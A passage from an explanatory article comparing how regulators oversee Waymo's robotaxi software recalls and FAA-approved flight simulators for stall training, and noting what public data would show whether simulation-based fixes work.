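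| Outside review | Recall filings, then a state ban | Public rulemaking and FAA evaluation of simulators | Regulators' review of the aircraft and its training |
| Public evidence | Dates, case counts and a list of changes | Accident findings, technical requirements and the kinds of data allowed | A brief statement about the simulator, and much more about the aircraft |

Waymo can update thousands of cars in two weeks because it owns them all. Speed is valuable when people are working on the road, but it also lets a company release a fix before the fix has been tried on many different road closures. The slower aviation process gave outsiders time to comment on the stall requirements, but airlines kept using simulators that were not held to those requirements for years after investigators had identified the problem.

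Regulators also review robotaxis and flight simulators at different points. Waymo decided on the June recall itself, and NHTSA (2026) replied with a letter acknowledging the notice and asking the company to check its details. Such a letter doesn't certify that a repair works, but the regulator can investigate later, as it did with the school buses. The FAA evaluates a full-stall simulator before airlines can use it for the required training, although its approval still relies partly on expert judgement.

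Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This can be true even if the closed-lane failures in construction zones remain unsolved, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the November cases, so they would not count as crashes.

Case reports also leave out most of the corrections that worked. If Waymo's engineers found a hundred faults in simulation and fixed them before release, none would appear in a recall, so the public record can't show how often simulation succeeds. It also can't show how much the simulator contributed to a repair when the company changes the software, the map of known closures and the remote assistance at the same time.

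The data needed to answer those questions has not been made public in any of these cases. For Waymo, the most useful data would be the number of closures its cars met before and after each update, and the results of running the old and new software through the same closures in simulation. If the old software failed in simulation as it had on the road, and the new software passed in simulation but failed on the road, engineers would have good reason to examine the simulator next.
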